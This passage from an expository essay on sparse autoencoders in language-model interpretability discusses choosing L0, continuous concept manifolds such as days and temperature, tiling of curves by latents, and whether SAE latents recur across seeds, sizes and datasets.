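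Two studies of Gemma 2 2B disagree about the best L0, and the number of latents they judged at a time may partly explain why. In the first-letter experiments, Chanin and colleagues judged individual latents and found the cleanest ones in the early layers at an L0 of 25 to 50. In layer 12, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso judged 16 latents at a time and found that the best L0 was near 200. Broad latents are less of a problem for a test that can combine 16 latents than for one that relies on a single latent. The studies also used different SAEs and tasks, so this is unlikely to be the only reason for the disagreement. The two results do not point to one correct L0 for the network.

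### Does a network have a true L0?

In the toy models, the way the researchers generated the data determines the true L0, but the best L0 for an SAE also depends on the size of its dictionary. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the 50-feature model, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11, because on average 7.6 of the 25 most common features were present at once. Even at that setting, the latents were still somewhat mixed because the dictionary was too narrow. An elbow near 200 for SAEs with 32,768 latents is therefore not an estimate of how many features Gemma uses per token.

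The true L0 is also only an average. If the five features in the smallest model were independent, nearly a third of inputs would contain more than two of them. An ordinary TopK SAE with k set to 2 would have to leave out at least one feature on those inputs, so by the researchers' theorem, training would still favor mixing features. BatchTopK's more flexible limit avoids this. In a language model, a full stop and the last word of a legal argument may well need very different numbers of features.

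The choice of text also matters. Dorrell found that real SAEs met the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training text but increasingly failed to meet them as the text became less similar to it. A dictionary suited to web pages might need a different L0 for computer code, even in the same network.

Strong evidence that L0 can be too low comes from a proof, toy models with known answers, and two language models where c_dec and classification performance agree. This evidence is also enough to reject the idea that L0 is a neutral choice between simplicity and accuracy. The evidence for a single correct value is much weaker, and all of it assumes that features are directions that are either present or absent. That assumption may not suit properties that vary continuously.

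The number of active features also depends on what counts as a feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the token "Canada" might activate four features, for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". A single SAE latent for Canada could cover all four. The birds at the start of this section have a true L0 of two under one description but only one under the absorbed description. Both descriptions reconstruct every activation exactly, so we need evidence about how the network uses the directions, like the ablation of "short", to determine which count is right.

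## What if the model's concepts are continuous?

Temperature is hard to describe with features that are either present or absent, because 70 degrees is more like 71 than like 20. A network could represent temperature along one direction, with higher temperatures farther along it, but the activations for such properties often lie on a manifold, a curve or surface that bends through several dimensions.

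In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for continuous concepts in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote prompts that differed in only one respect, such as the temperature outside, and used PCA to plot the activations. Days of the week lay around a loop, years along a helix, and colours on a bowl-shaped surface with hue running around it.

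A loop makes sense for the days of the week. Monday appears in contexts much like those of Sunday and Tuesday, and less like those of Thursday. If the similarity of two days depends only on how far apart they are, no day can be at the end of a line. A loop also suits questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, because moving four days ahead is the same fraction of a turn from any starting day.

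A single direction cannot represent a loop. Measuring only how far an activation lies in Monday's direction cannot distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, because they are equally far from Monday on opposite sides. An exact description needs two coordinates, even though the angle alone gives the position on the loop.

### Moving activations along the curve

Such a curve might have no effect on the network's output. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues sorted their prompts into five to ten bins by temperature and averaged the activations in each. They then moved one prompt's activation in small steps from each average to the next, and recorded the probabilities of words from "freezing" to "burning". The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably, as they did for colours, ages and days. The activations therefore affect what the model writes about temperature. But the path between neighbouring averages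 was straight, and the researchers did not report comparing it with another path, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether the curve itself matters.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in a later layer of the same model. They asked the model questions about days, months, letters and ages, averaged the activations by correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. When they steered the activations along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. When they steered along a straight line, the answer jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle of some paths unrelated words became more likely than any one answer.

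They also fitted a curve to the model's outputs. When the right answer is Friday, for example, the model gives most of the remaining probability to nearby days, so the output distributions form a loop too. The table shows how well two measures of distance between activations correlated with distance along the output curve.

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
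| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Part of the steering result is expected, because the curve passes through the average activation for every day and the straight line does not. Wurgaft and colleagues' test in the other direction is more persuasive. They searched for interventions that would make the outputs follow their natural path, and the activations they found bent along the fitted curve.

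*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar effect for a concept without named steps like Tuesday. A language model was predicting numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 300, and the researchers tried to shift the mean to 500. Steering in a straight line made the predicted spread much too wide, while steering along the curve kept it about right.

### How many latents cover a circle?

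Suppose that a feature's activations lie evenly around a circle of radius one, and that an SAE can use only one latent at a time. If its N latents point in evenly spaced directions, no activation is more than an angle of π/N from the nearest one. For an activation at an angle φ from its latent, the best strength is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin²φ. The worst squared error is therefore

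sin²(π/N).

| Latents | Arc covered by each | Worst squared error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 45° | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 15° | 0.02 | 0.006 |

Every extra latent lowers the error, so the number of "concepts" found on the circle depends on how many latents the analyst chooses to use. The k-means error also falls with every extra group, but gaps between the eight points on a line made two and four groups better than three, and a circle has no gaps. The position of the cuts is also arbitrary, because turning all the latents by the same angle leaves every figure in the table unchanged. Days of the week are a partial exception because, unlike colours and temperatures, there is a fixed number of them. If their activations sat at exactly seven points, seven latents would leave no error and an eighth would add nothing.

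Covering a continuous feature this way is called tiling, and it depends on L0 as well as dictionary size. If two latents can be active at once, four directions at right angles reconstruct the whole circle exactly. (Two directions would be enough if latents could be negative.) But adding more latents still lowers the L1 penalty. Halfway between two of the four directions, the total weight is 1.41, as it was for the blue square, while a latent pointing straight at the activation needs a weight of only 1. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on a circle. As they added latents, the loss fell slightly and each latent fired on a shorter arc.

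Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. Take a feature that occupies d dimensions with strength t, and an SAE that can use at most k latents to describe it. If k is less than d, keeping every reconstruction within a distance ε of the activation takes at least

C(t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents, where C does not depend on ε. With one latent active at a time, halving the permitted distance doubles this minimum for a circle and multiplies it by eight for a feature with four dimensions. If k is at least d, the feature need not split at all.

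They also prove that an L1 penalty encourages splitting even when it isn't necessary. If a dictionary has one latent for each of the feature's perpendicular axes, turning a spare latent towards the diagonal between the axes eventually lowers the loss. They argue that splitting continues until there are roughly (t/λ)^(d − 1) latents, where λ is the penalty weight. If they are right, the analyst's penalty determines how many pieces a feature splits into. This could explain some of the feature splitting seen in larger dictionaries, such as the separate latents for each weekday.

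### Does tiling use up latents that rarer features need?

Going from eight latents to nine on the circle cuts the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.040. Using the ninth latent for a separate feature of strength one would instead remove a squared error of 1 whenever that feature occurred. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, the ninth latent should be used for the circle only if the other feature is less than about 1/100 as common as the circle. For the twenty-fifth latent, the other feature would have to be less than about 1/2,200 as common.

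Michaud and colleagues built a general model of this trade-off. They rank features by frequency and assume that the i-th feature's frequency is proportional to i^−(1 + α) and that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. The SAE divides its latents among the features to minimise the total loss. If β is larger than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary size N. If β is smaller, that number grows only as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents would find about five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

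A small β is a problem because the loss falls so slowly that adding another latent to the same feature always reduces it further. The circle with one active latent is not much of a problem, since its error falls roughly as 1/N². Features with more dimensions are more concerning. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions.

They leave open whether real SAEs have this problem. They estimate α from how quickly firing frequency falls with rank in two Gemma Scope SAEs. The exponents were 0.57 and 0.74, which they interpret as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponent in their model is 1 + α, so these figures would make α negative, and tiling would then not crowd out other features. They also point out that latent frequencies may be a poor guide to feature frequencies.

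They also checked how close each latent's direction was to its nearest neighbour's. On a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity above 0.97 only if there are at least 26 latents. In some Gemma Scope SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour that close. In the one SAE they examined further, all of those neighbours were dead. This is some evidence against heavy tiling, at least of simple curves. An SAE for the image classifier Inception v1 had many more close neighbours, but they could be duplicates.

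Variation in strength is probably the best reason for optimism. When the researchers varied the strength between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about 2d latents, one for each end of each axis. This seems at first to conflict with the argument about L1 penalties, since a latent that points straight at the activation reduces the weight by the same proportion at any strength.

The encoder probably explains the difference. Dalili and Mahdavi's proof assumes a fixed strength and the best possible weights for every input, but a real SAE has to compute its weights in one pass. A ReLU latent fires when the activation extends far enough in its direction, so it cannot pick out a fixed arc of the circle when strength varies. With a threshold of 0.9, it fires within 26 degrees of its direction at strength 1, within 63 degrees at strength 2, and never at strength 0.5.

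### Each design assumes an arrangement of concepts

*Projecting Assumptions* extends this point into a general argument about SAEs. An SAE's design restricts the shape of the region in which a latent can fire, so a latent can match a concept only if the concept's activations fill a region of that shape.

| Design | Where a latent can fire | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
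| TopK | Where its score is among the k highest | Concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point, compared with other points | Concepts are far apart |

TopK latents could cut a circle into arcs even if the feature's strength varied, because, ignoring constant offsets, doubling an activation doubles all the scores and leaves their order unchanged. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on features of varying strength, so their reassuring result may not apply to TopK.

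*Projecting Assumptions* tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified a cluster perfectly when a straight line could separate it from the others. For a cluster surrounded by others, their F1 scores never exceeded 0.5. A second test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

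The researchers designed SpaDE to avoid both problems. Its latents are points instead of directions, and their weights add up to one. In the first test, it identified both kinds of cluster perfectly but split one cluster in two. It also has trouble when several features are present at once. Suppose an activation is the sum of a position on the loop of days and a position on the curve of temperatures. Points close to such activations represent combinations such as "hot Tuesday", and Bhalla and colleagues prove that, when the two features are perpendicular, none of these points lies near either curve. This is the "blue square" problem again. On Llama, SpaDE explained only about 62 per cent of the variance, compared with at least 84 per cent for the other designs.

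The tests are good evidence that changing the design can change which concepts an SAE finds. They do not show which design to use on a real network, because that depends on how the network arranges its concepts, which is what the analyst was hoping to learn from the SAE.

### Compact, shattered and diluted curves

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways for an SAE to represent a curve. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents describes the whole curve, as four directions describe a circle. In shattering, different latents cover different stretches. In dilution, several overlapping latents fire on each stretch, and the SAE uses far more latents in total than it needs to describe the curve.

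To see when each occurs, they placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, in a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of points on four of the shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and k from 3 to 25. At the lowest values of k, unrelated shapes shared latents and each shape was shattered. Intermediate values gave compact capture, and high values gave dilution.

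The paper is inconsistent about where the middle range lies. One analysis finds the best capture near k = 4, and another finds the clearest groups of latents at about 8 to 16. The second range is easier to explain because the shapes occupy 2.6 dimensions each on average, so describing four of them exactly requires about 10.5 active latents. If that explanation is right, the sharing of latents at k = 3 or 4 may be hedging caused by too low an L0.

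The researchers then examined SAEs of five designs trained on Llama, with L0 values of roughly 64 to 256. They rebuilt each curve from its most useful latents and counted how many they needed before the reconstruction stopped improving. The number was well above the curve's dimension, so none of the designs captured the curves compactly on average. Each latent for days covered part of the loop. Some latents for years covered a decade, while others fired on years with the same last digit.

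If SAEs scatter a curve across many latents, an analyst might still reassemble it afterwards. Grouping latents by direction doesn't work well, because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of firing. They set sᵢ to +1 when latent i is active and −1 when it is not, and fit a model in which the probability of a pattern is proportional to

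exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum counts each pair of latents once. This is the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other latents. Both signs are informative. Latents that capture a curve compactly fire together, while latents on different stretches exclude each other. A clustering algorithm then groups latents with strong links of either sign.

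In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, this measure clearly separated the three groups. A simpler measure of how often latents fire together also did so, but similarity of direction did not. On a whole SAE for Llama, the method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the researchers had not looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

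The discovery is encouraging, but Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround. It works best on compact or shattered curves, and the SAEs for Llama mostly produced diluted ones. Latents for topics that rarely appear together may also exclude each other without belonging to one curve. The last step is a form of clustering, so the analyst must again choose how finely to group.

### Latents with more than one dimension

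Dalili and Mahdavi change the SAE instead. In their subspace-aware SAE, each unit is a block of several directions. The SAE keeps the blocks with the strongest total response, and every direction in them can contribute. Training penalizes a block for using more dimensions than it needs, but not for each direction that is active. A circle then needs only one active block wherever the activation lies, so splitting it into arcs doesn't reduce the number of active blocks. They prove that if blocks have at least as many dimensions as the feature and the penalty is not too strong, the best solution for that feature alone puts all of it in one block.

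They trained the new SAE on GPT-2 small with 2,048 blocks of six directions each and ten blocks active at a time. One block responded to days, months, years and seasons, whereas earlier researchers had found 35 latents for days, months and years in an ordinary SAE. The new SAE had a lower absorption score (0.046) than five ordinary designs trained on the same data, the best of which scored 0.114. Its latents were about as easy to describe as those of the best designs, but it explained slightly less variance.

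The analyst also chooses the block size. The researchers' PCA suggests that words for time need 14 dimensions to account for 90 per cent of their variance in GPT-2. A block of six is therefore too small for their theorem to apply if time is one feature, and it has merged several features if days, months and years are separate. The researchers' plot shows the seasons in order around a circle, but they had fitted it to put the months in calendar order, so it is weak evidence that the block itself has this shape.

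### Is the curve the model's own unit?

Someone who believes that interpretability can recover a model's own concepts could reply that only the cuts are arbitrary. Eight latents and 24 latents describe the same circle, so the circle is the concept. Bhalla and colleagues take roughly this view and suggest that curves and surfaces are likely to be the network's units of computation. When they compared different SAEs, individual latents matched poorly, but the latents' joint activity along a given curve was very similar. As the researchers note, any SAE that reconstructs activations well has to preserve their arrangement, so this agreement shows only that the curve is present in the activations, which PCA had already shown.

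Finding a curve is also fairly easy. If activations change gradually, varying the prompts in one respect will nearly always produce one. In prompts where a person's age always equalled the temperature outside, the activations would probably lie on a curve too, but nobody would call that a concept. Wurgaft and colleagues likewise decided in advance which activations to average and connect. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) describes a way to learn the activation curve without labels, but it still evaluates the outputs against a curve fitted through labelled averages.

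The steering experiments are better evidence because they show that steering off the curve disrupts the model's answers. For days, months, letters and ages, I think the curve is a better candidate for the model's own unit than any set of latents that tiles it. The experiments give no reason to divide the curve in one particular way, except that English has seven names for days and twelve for months. But they cover only a few simple properties, and researchers at one company, Goodfire, took part in much of the work, so replication by others would help.

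Treating curves as units also requires deciding what counts as one curve. Years in Llama lie along a helix, which is the sum of a circle and a straight line. An analyst could treat the helix as one unit, or as a circle that represents the last digit and a line that represents the passing decades. Both accounts describe the same activations exactly. To decide between them, the analyst could try changing the last digit while leaving the decade alone, and see whether the model's answers change to match.

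## Which concepts survive a change of size, data or random seed?

Llama's representation of years can be described exactly in two ways. Under certain conditions, though, a set of activations has only one sparse description, so two analysts who both find an exact one must find the same units. Much of this theory is older than SAEs. It suggests retraining an SAE with a different size, dataset or random seed and checking which latents reappear.

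### When only one dictionary fits

Suppose first that we know the dictionary A and only need the code z. If two codes z and z′ each use at most K units and rebuild the same activation, then A(z − z′) = 0, and z − z′ has at most 2K non-zero entries. The two codes must therefore be identical if no combination of 2K or fewer directions cancels out. A slightly stronger condition also limits the effect of small errors:

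‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries,

where γ is a positive constant. The directions have to be well separated, but only in groups of 2K, so an overcomplete dictionary can meet the condition. Four directions in one plane, at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, fail it for K = 2. An activation at 45 degrees lies between four different pairs of them, and each pair rebuilds it exactly.

If we don't know the dictionary either, we can recover it only if the data are varied enough. Suppose K = 2 and feature strengths vary freely. Inputs with only "blue" and "square" fill part of one plane, and inputs with only "blue" and "large" fill part of another. The two planes meet in a line, the "blue" direction. A rival dictionary could cover each plane with its own pair of units and have none on that line, but it would need more units in total. A counting argument shows that a rival with the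 same number of units as the original must have one on every such line.

Peng and colleagues credit uniqueness results of this kind to several earlier papers, including Hillar and Sommer's *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). The guarantee covers only alternatives with the same number of units, M, and the same limit, K. It also requires data in which every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. The earlier example of three colours and three shapes doesn't meet this requirement, because nothing is both blue and red. If all blue squares also have the same strengths, they produce a single point, which one "blue square" latent can describe fully.

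Trained SAEs can fail to meet the conditions in other ways. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* points out that most SAE latents cannot be negative, so dictionaries often contain pairs of nearly opposite directions that almost cancel. Reconstruction is never exact, and a one-pass encoder may not find the best code even for a good dictionary. The paper also proves that some dictionaries allow two equally accurate encoders that use different latents. An SAE could therefore learn the same directions in every run but activate them on different inputs.

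The paper's remedy is to allow negative weights, to penalise directions that are used together but far from perpendicular, and to give the encoder five steps instead of one. On artificial data made from 4,096 random directions, this raised the average similarity between matched directions in different runs from 0.61 to 0.999. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the similarity fell slightly, from 0.81 to 0.80, even though reconstruction improved. Negative weights alone gave the highest similarity on Pythia, 0.87. The paper attributes the remaining disagreement between runs to the training process. That may be right, but Pythia's activations may also not come from a dictionary like the artificial one.

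### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M. The training data was the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, and the SAEs differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights.

Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers paired them before comparing them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent in one SAE its own partner in the other and maximizes the average similarity between partners. They ran it separately on the encoder and decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3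 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it would fire. The latent assigned to it in the other SAE had a similarity of about 0.1 and responded to fragments inside longer words.

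The overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents or a larger k, and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty, which helps explain why Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs of the same size agreed so much more closely. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

That conclusion is reasonable for a single SAE, but the experiment leaves two possible explanations. Several dictionaries may fit the data equally well, or one may be best and training may fail to find it. A theorem in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) separates the two. If the best dictionary is unique and training finds it, then as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it will converge to the same latents as one trained on all of it.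 More data alone does not guarantee either condition.

Their experiments also show that good reconstruction implies little about the latents. A BatchTopK SAE for Gemma 2 2B trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reconstruction quality of one trained on 500 million, but only 2 per cent of its latents strictly matched latents in the larger run. With 50 million tokens, the share was 29 per cent.

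### Latents that do not return

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and k = 64. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar direction, again using a similarity threshold of 0.7. The average latent reappeared in about three-quarters of them. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

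The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their descriptions mentioned substrings more than three times as often. Switching off random groups of unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction than switching off random groups of stable ones, although the unstable groups were four times as large. So the 42 per cent that Paulo and Belrose report probably understates how reproducible SAEs are for the purposes that matter most, although the two studies used different models and different rules for a match.

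The unstable latents also had structure as a group. They occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the main directions of one run's unstable group accounted well for the unstable group in another run. Different runs seemed to find the same region of the space but different axes within it. The researchers reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 80 of them in general positions and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from any seed, but a feature from the other 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time.

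Something similar should happen with the circle in the previous section, where rotating all the latents by the same angle does not change the error. If the network uses a plane and not particular axes within it, two SAEs can find different axes and still both identify the plane correctly. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way. More training does not seem to eliminate unstable latents, since their share levelled off at around 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

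### The atomic theory

The strongest case that networks have stable units of their own comes from Peng and colleagues, who think the variation between SAEs is compatible with a single underlying dictionary. Their postulate is that a language model's representation of an input x is exactly

f(x) = Az(x),

where A contains M directions of length one, z(x) has at most K non-zero entries and none below zero, and A meets the separation condition given earlier. They call the M features atomic.

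Their first theorem extends the older uniqueness result to dictionaries of different sizes. Suppose that every combination of K features occurs, with strengths that vary freely. Then no other well-separated dictionary can describe every input exactly with fewer than K units at a time. A dictionary with even one unit fewer than M needs at least 2K units for some input. A dictionary with the same M and K must be the same dictionary. Larger dictionaries remain possible, since anyone can add redundant units. The theorems have computer-checked proofs.

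No SAE has room for every feature or reconstructs perfectly, so the first theorem does not apply directly to any SAE that people train. The second, which the researchers call the recovery principle, covers SAEs that are too small. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs in which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the total of these shares for all features after the m most common. An SAE with m latents will recover feature i if

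pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M.

Common features come first because leaving them out adds a lot of error. An SAE with one latent for each of the m most common features makes errors only when a rarer feature is present, so its average error is at most roughly proportional to T(m). An SAE that lacks a feature much more common than all of those rarer ones combined makes an error nearly every time that feature appears, so its average error is much higher. Any SAE whose error is close to the best possible must therefore include that feature. The hard part of the proof is showing that a set of other latents, each approximating the feature in a few contexts, can't replace a latent for the feature itself.

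Suppose six features are active in 90, 60, 30, 15, 4 and 1 per cent of inputs, with two active in each input, and C is 5. With four latents, T(4) is 5 per cent, so the theorem guarantees every feature above 25 per cent, namely the first three. With five latents, T(5) is 1 per cent and the theorem guarantees the first four. With three latents, T(3) is 20 per cent and it guarantees none.

The guarantee is weak in practice. If the share of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−α, with α above 1, the number of features guaranteed for a dictionary of m latents grows in proportion to m^(1 − 1/α). For α = 2, making the dictionary 256 times as large, from 512 to 131,072 latents, multiplies that number by only 16. If α is below 1, there is no guarantee. Michaud and colleagues measured exponents below 1 for Gemma Scope latents, so the guarantee would not apply there if latents were a good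 guide to features. In Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees, so the bound may be loose.

The recovery principle assumes that any feature sometimes occurs without any other. This excludes pairs such as "bird" and "animal", because every bird is an animal. A third theorem covers families in which a specific feature never occurs without a general one. It predicts that a large enough SAE will have a latent for the general feature and one for each specific feature, each firing on the same inputs as its feature. However, the theorem allows the specific feature to be stronger than the general one, which excludes the exact cancellation that lets absorption occur without penalty.

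### Nine sizes, two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these ideas on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, usually so a search engine can compare texts. They trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million texts, repeatedly doubling the number of latents from 512 to 131,072 and raising k in steps from 32 to 128.

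If the theory is right, many latents in a small SAE should have a match in every larger one. At 4,096 latents, 72.6 per cent of the directions for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron had such a match at a threshold of 0.7. The table gives more results for Gemini. In its last column, the smaller SAE has k = 128 and the larger SAEs are unchanged.

| Latents | Match in another seed, same size | Match in every larger SAE | Same, with k = 128 |
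|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

Changing only the random seed loses 13 per cent of the latents in the SAE with 4,096 latents and nearly half in the one with 32,768. Changing the size adds a fairly small further loss for the two larger SAEs. This is good evidence against the idea that a bigger dictionary replaces everything with finer versions. It is weaker evidence for a complete list of atoms, because the latents added in large SAEs are the least likely to reappear.

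Persistent latents also tended to be more common than non-persistent ones, which is consistent with the theory. In SAEs with 16,384 to 65,536 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80 to 92 per cent of the time. The pattern was weaker in the smallest SAEs.

The researchers also ran k-means on the same embeddings. As the number of clusters grew, the clusters got smaller, whereas larger SAEs kept about as many common latents as smaller ones and added a long tail of rare ones. The researchers acknowledge that this difference is partly arithmetic. Every text belongs to exactly one cluster, so the average cluster must shrink 256-fold between 512 clusters and 131,072, and any text in a new cluster must come from an old one. An SAE can keep "music" and add "jazz" because both may be active on one text. The comparison therefore shows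 how a limit of one unit per item affects coarse concepts, but it doesn't show that the surviving coarse latents belong to the network.

Changing the training data was a harder test. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the full collection, on the parts with and without Wikipedia-based datasets, and on two random groups of datasets. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched across pairs of these SAEs. For principal components, the figure was mostly zero and never above 15 per cent. PCA is a weak baseline, since its directions depend on the overall spread of the data and each must be perpendicular to the rest. Some of the SAE pairs also shared training data, because the full collection contains the other sets. But even 26 per cent is thousands of latents, far more than would match by chance in a space of 3,000 or 4,000 dimensions.

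### The letter that vanished and came back

The third theorem has the most surprising implication, that a general latent lost to splitting should return in a larger SAE. Peng and colleagues looked for latents that identify the first letters of words, the continents and countries of cities, and the biological groups of species. On average, latents at every level of these hierarchies were most accurate in SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

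Some general latents disappeared at intermediate SAE sizes. In the smallest SAE for Gemini, the best latent for words starting with A fired on 96 per cent of words starting with "ab" and 99 per cent of those starting with "as". At 2,048 latents, these figures fell to 24 and 39 per cent, and the SAE had separate latents for "ab" and "as". At 131,072 latents, the figures rose again to 95 and 98 per cent, though the SAE still had latents for "ab" and "as".

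But the largest SAE also had four times the k of the other two. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs k = 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They accept that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work would suggest. The letter is therefore better evidence that a suitable sparsity level keeps general concepts than that a larger SAE brings them back.

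The analyst still has to choose k, and the recovery principle assumes that it equals the true K, which nobody knows for a real model. In the researchers' simulations, some error in k was tolerable, but setting it much too low was damaging, especially to which inputs the latents fired on. In principle, the units are still less arbitrary than if they simply depended on the settings, because the right k would be a fact about the network. But analysts would first have to find it. Raising k to 128 in the 4,096-latent SAE reduced its persistence, though part of that drop probably comes from comparing it with larger SAEs that mostly had a smaller k.

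### How similar is a match?

A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost never that close, so matches at this level are not due to chance. But the matched directions can still represent different concepts, such as "blue square" and "blue".

Peng and colleagues' own explanation of splitting has the same problem. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for "pet", "cat" and "dog", and that every pet is either a cat or a dog.

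- With one latent for the family, an SAE learns the direction 2·pet + cat + dog, which fires on all pets.
- With two latents, it learns pet + cat and pet + dog, and nothing fires on all pets.
- With three, it can learn "pet", "cat" and "dog".

When the latents are scaled to length one, the single family latent has a similarity of 0.87 to each of the two combined latents and 0.82 to "pet". By the usual test, the family latent would therefore count as persisting at every size, including the size with no general latent.

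Comparing when latents fire avoids some of this. By that measure, with a correlation of at least 0.7, 59.7 per cent of Gemini latents and 66.4 per cent of Nemotron latents persisted at 4,096. Both figures are slightly lower than those for directions. But correlation can also match latents for different concepts. If two latents are rare, and one fires on about half of the inputs that activate the other and on nothing else, their correlation is about 0.7. A latent for cats could therefore just about count as a match for a latent for pets. The researchers also tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.8, but a much higher one would be needed to exclude the family latent's match with "pet + cat".

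### Would chat models behave the same way?

Embedding models are a favourable place to look for atoms, because they produce one vector per text and are trained to make it summarise what the text is about. A chat model produces a vector for each token at each layer, and some of what these vectors contain only helps to choose the next word. Nemotron's makers had also fine-tuned it on the datasets used for the SAE. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the activations inside ordinary language models next. Paulo and Belrose's 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B gives some reason to expect less agreement there, although TopK SAEs of that size may need a better k or more training.

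Continuous features are a problem for the postulate itself. Suppose a feature's activations cover a whole circle centred on zero, so that both x and −x occur. Each has a code with at most K positive entries, so adding the two codes gives a positive combination of at most 2K directions that equals zero, which the separation condition forbids. If the circle is centred elsewhere, a few directions around it can meet the condition. But those directions then occur almost only with each other, so the data lack the variety that the uniqueness theorem needs, and a rotated set of directions would work equally well.

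Peng and colleagues reply that curves are compatible with atoms. They took twelve month-related latents from the largest Gemini SAE, applied PCA only to how strongly each fired on the 366 dates of the year, and still found the curve. This shows that latents that fire on overlapping dates can reproduce a curve, but not that there are twelve atoms, because latents that tile a circle overlap in the same way. Dates are also a poor test because English already divides the year into twelve months. Temperatures or hues would be better, and the researchers report a similar result for colours, though they chose the latents after looking at the data.

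### A method that agrees with itself

If training often misses the best dictionary, better training should make runs agree. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) propose consistent sparse dictionary learning (ConSDL), which replaces the encoder with the classical approach of solving an optimisation problem for each input. An L1 penalty selects the active units, a second step recalculates their strengths without the penalty, and the method then updates the dictionary. An extra term penalises units that fire together if they point in similar directions.

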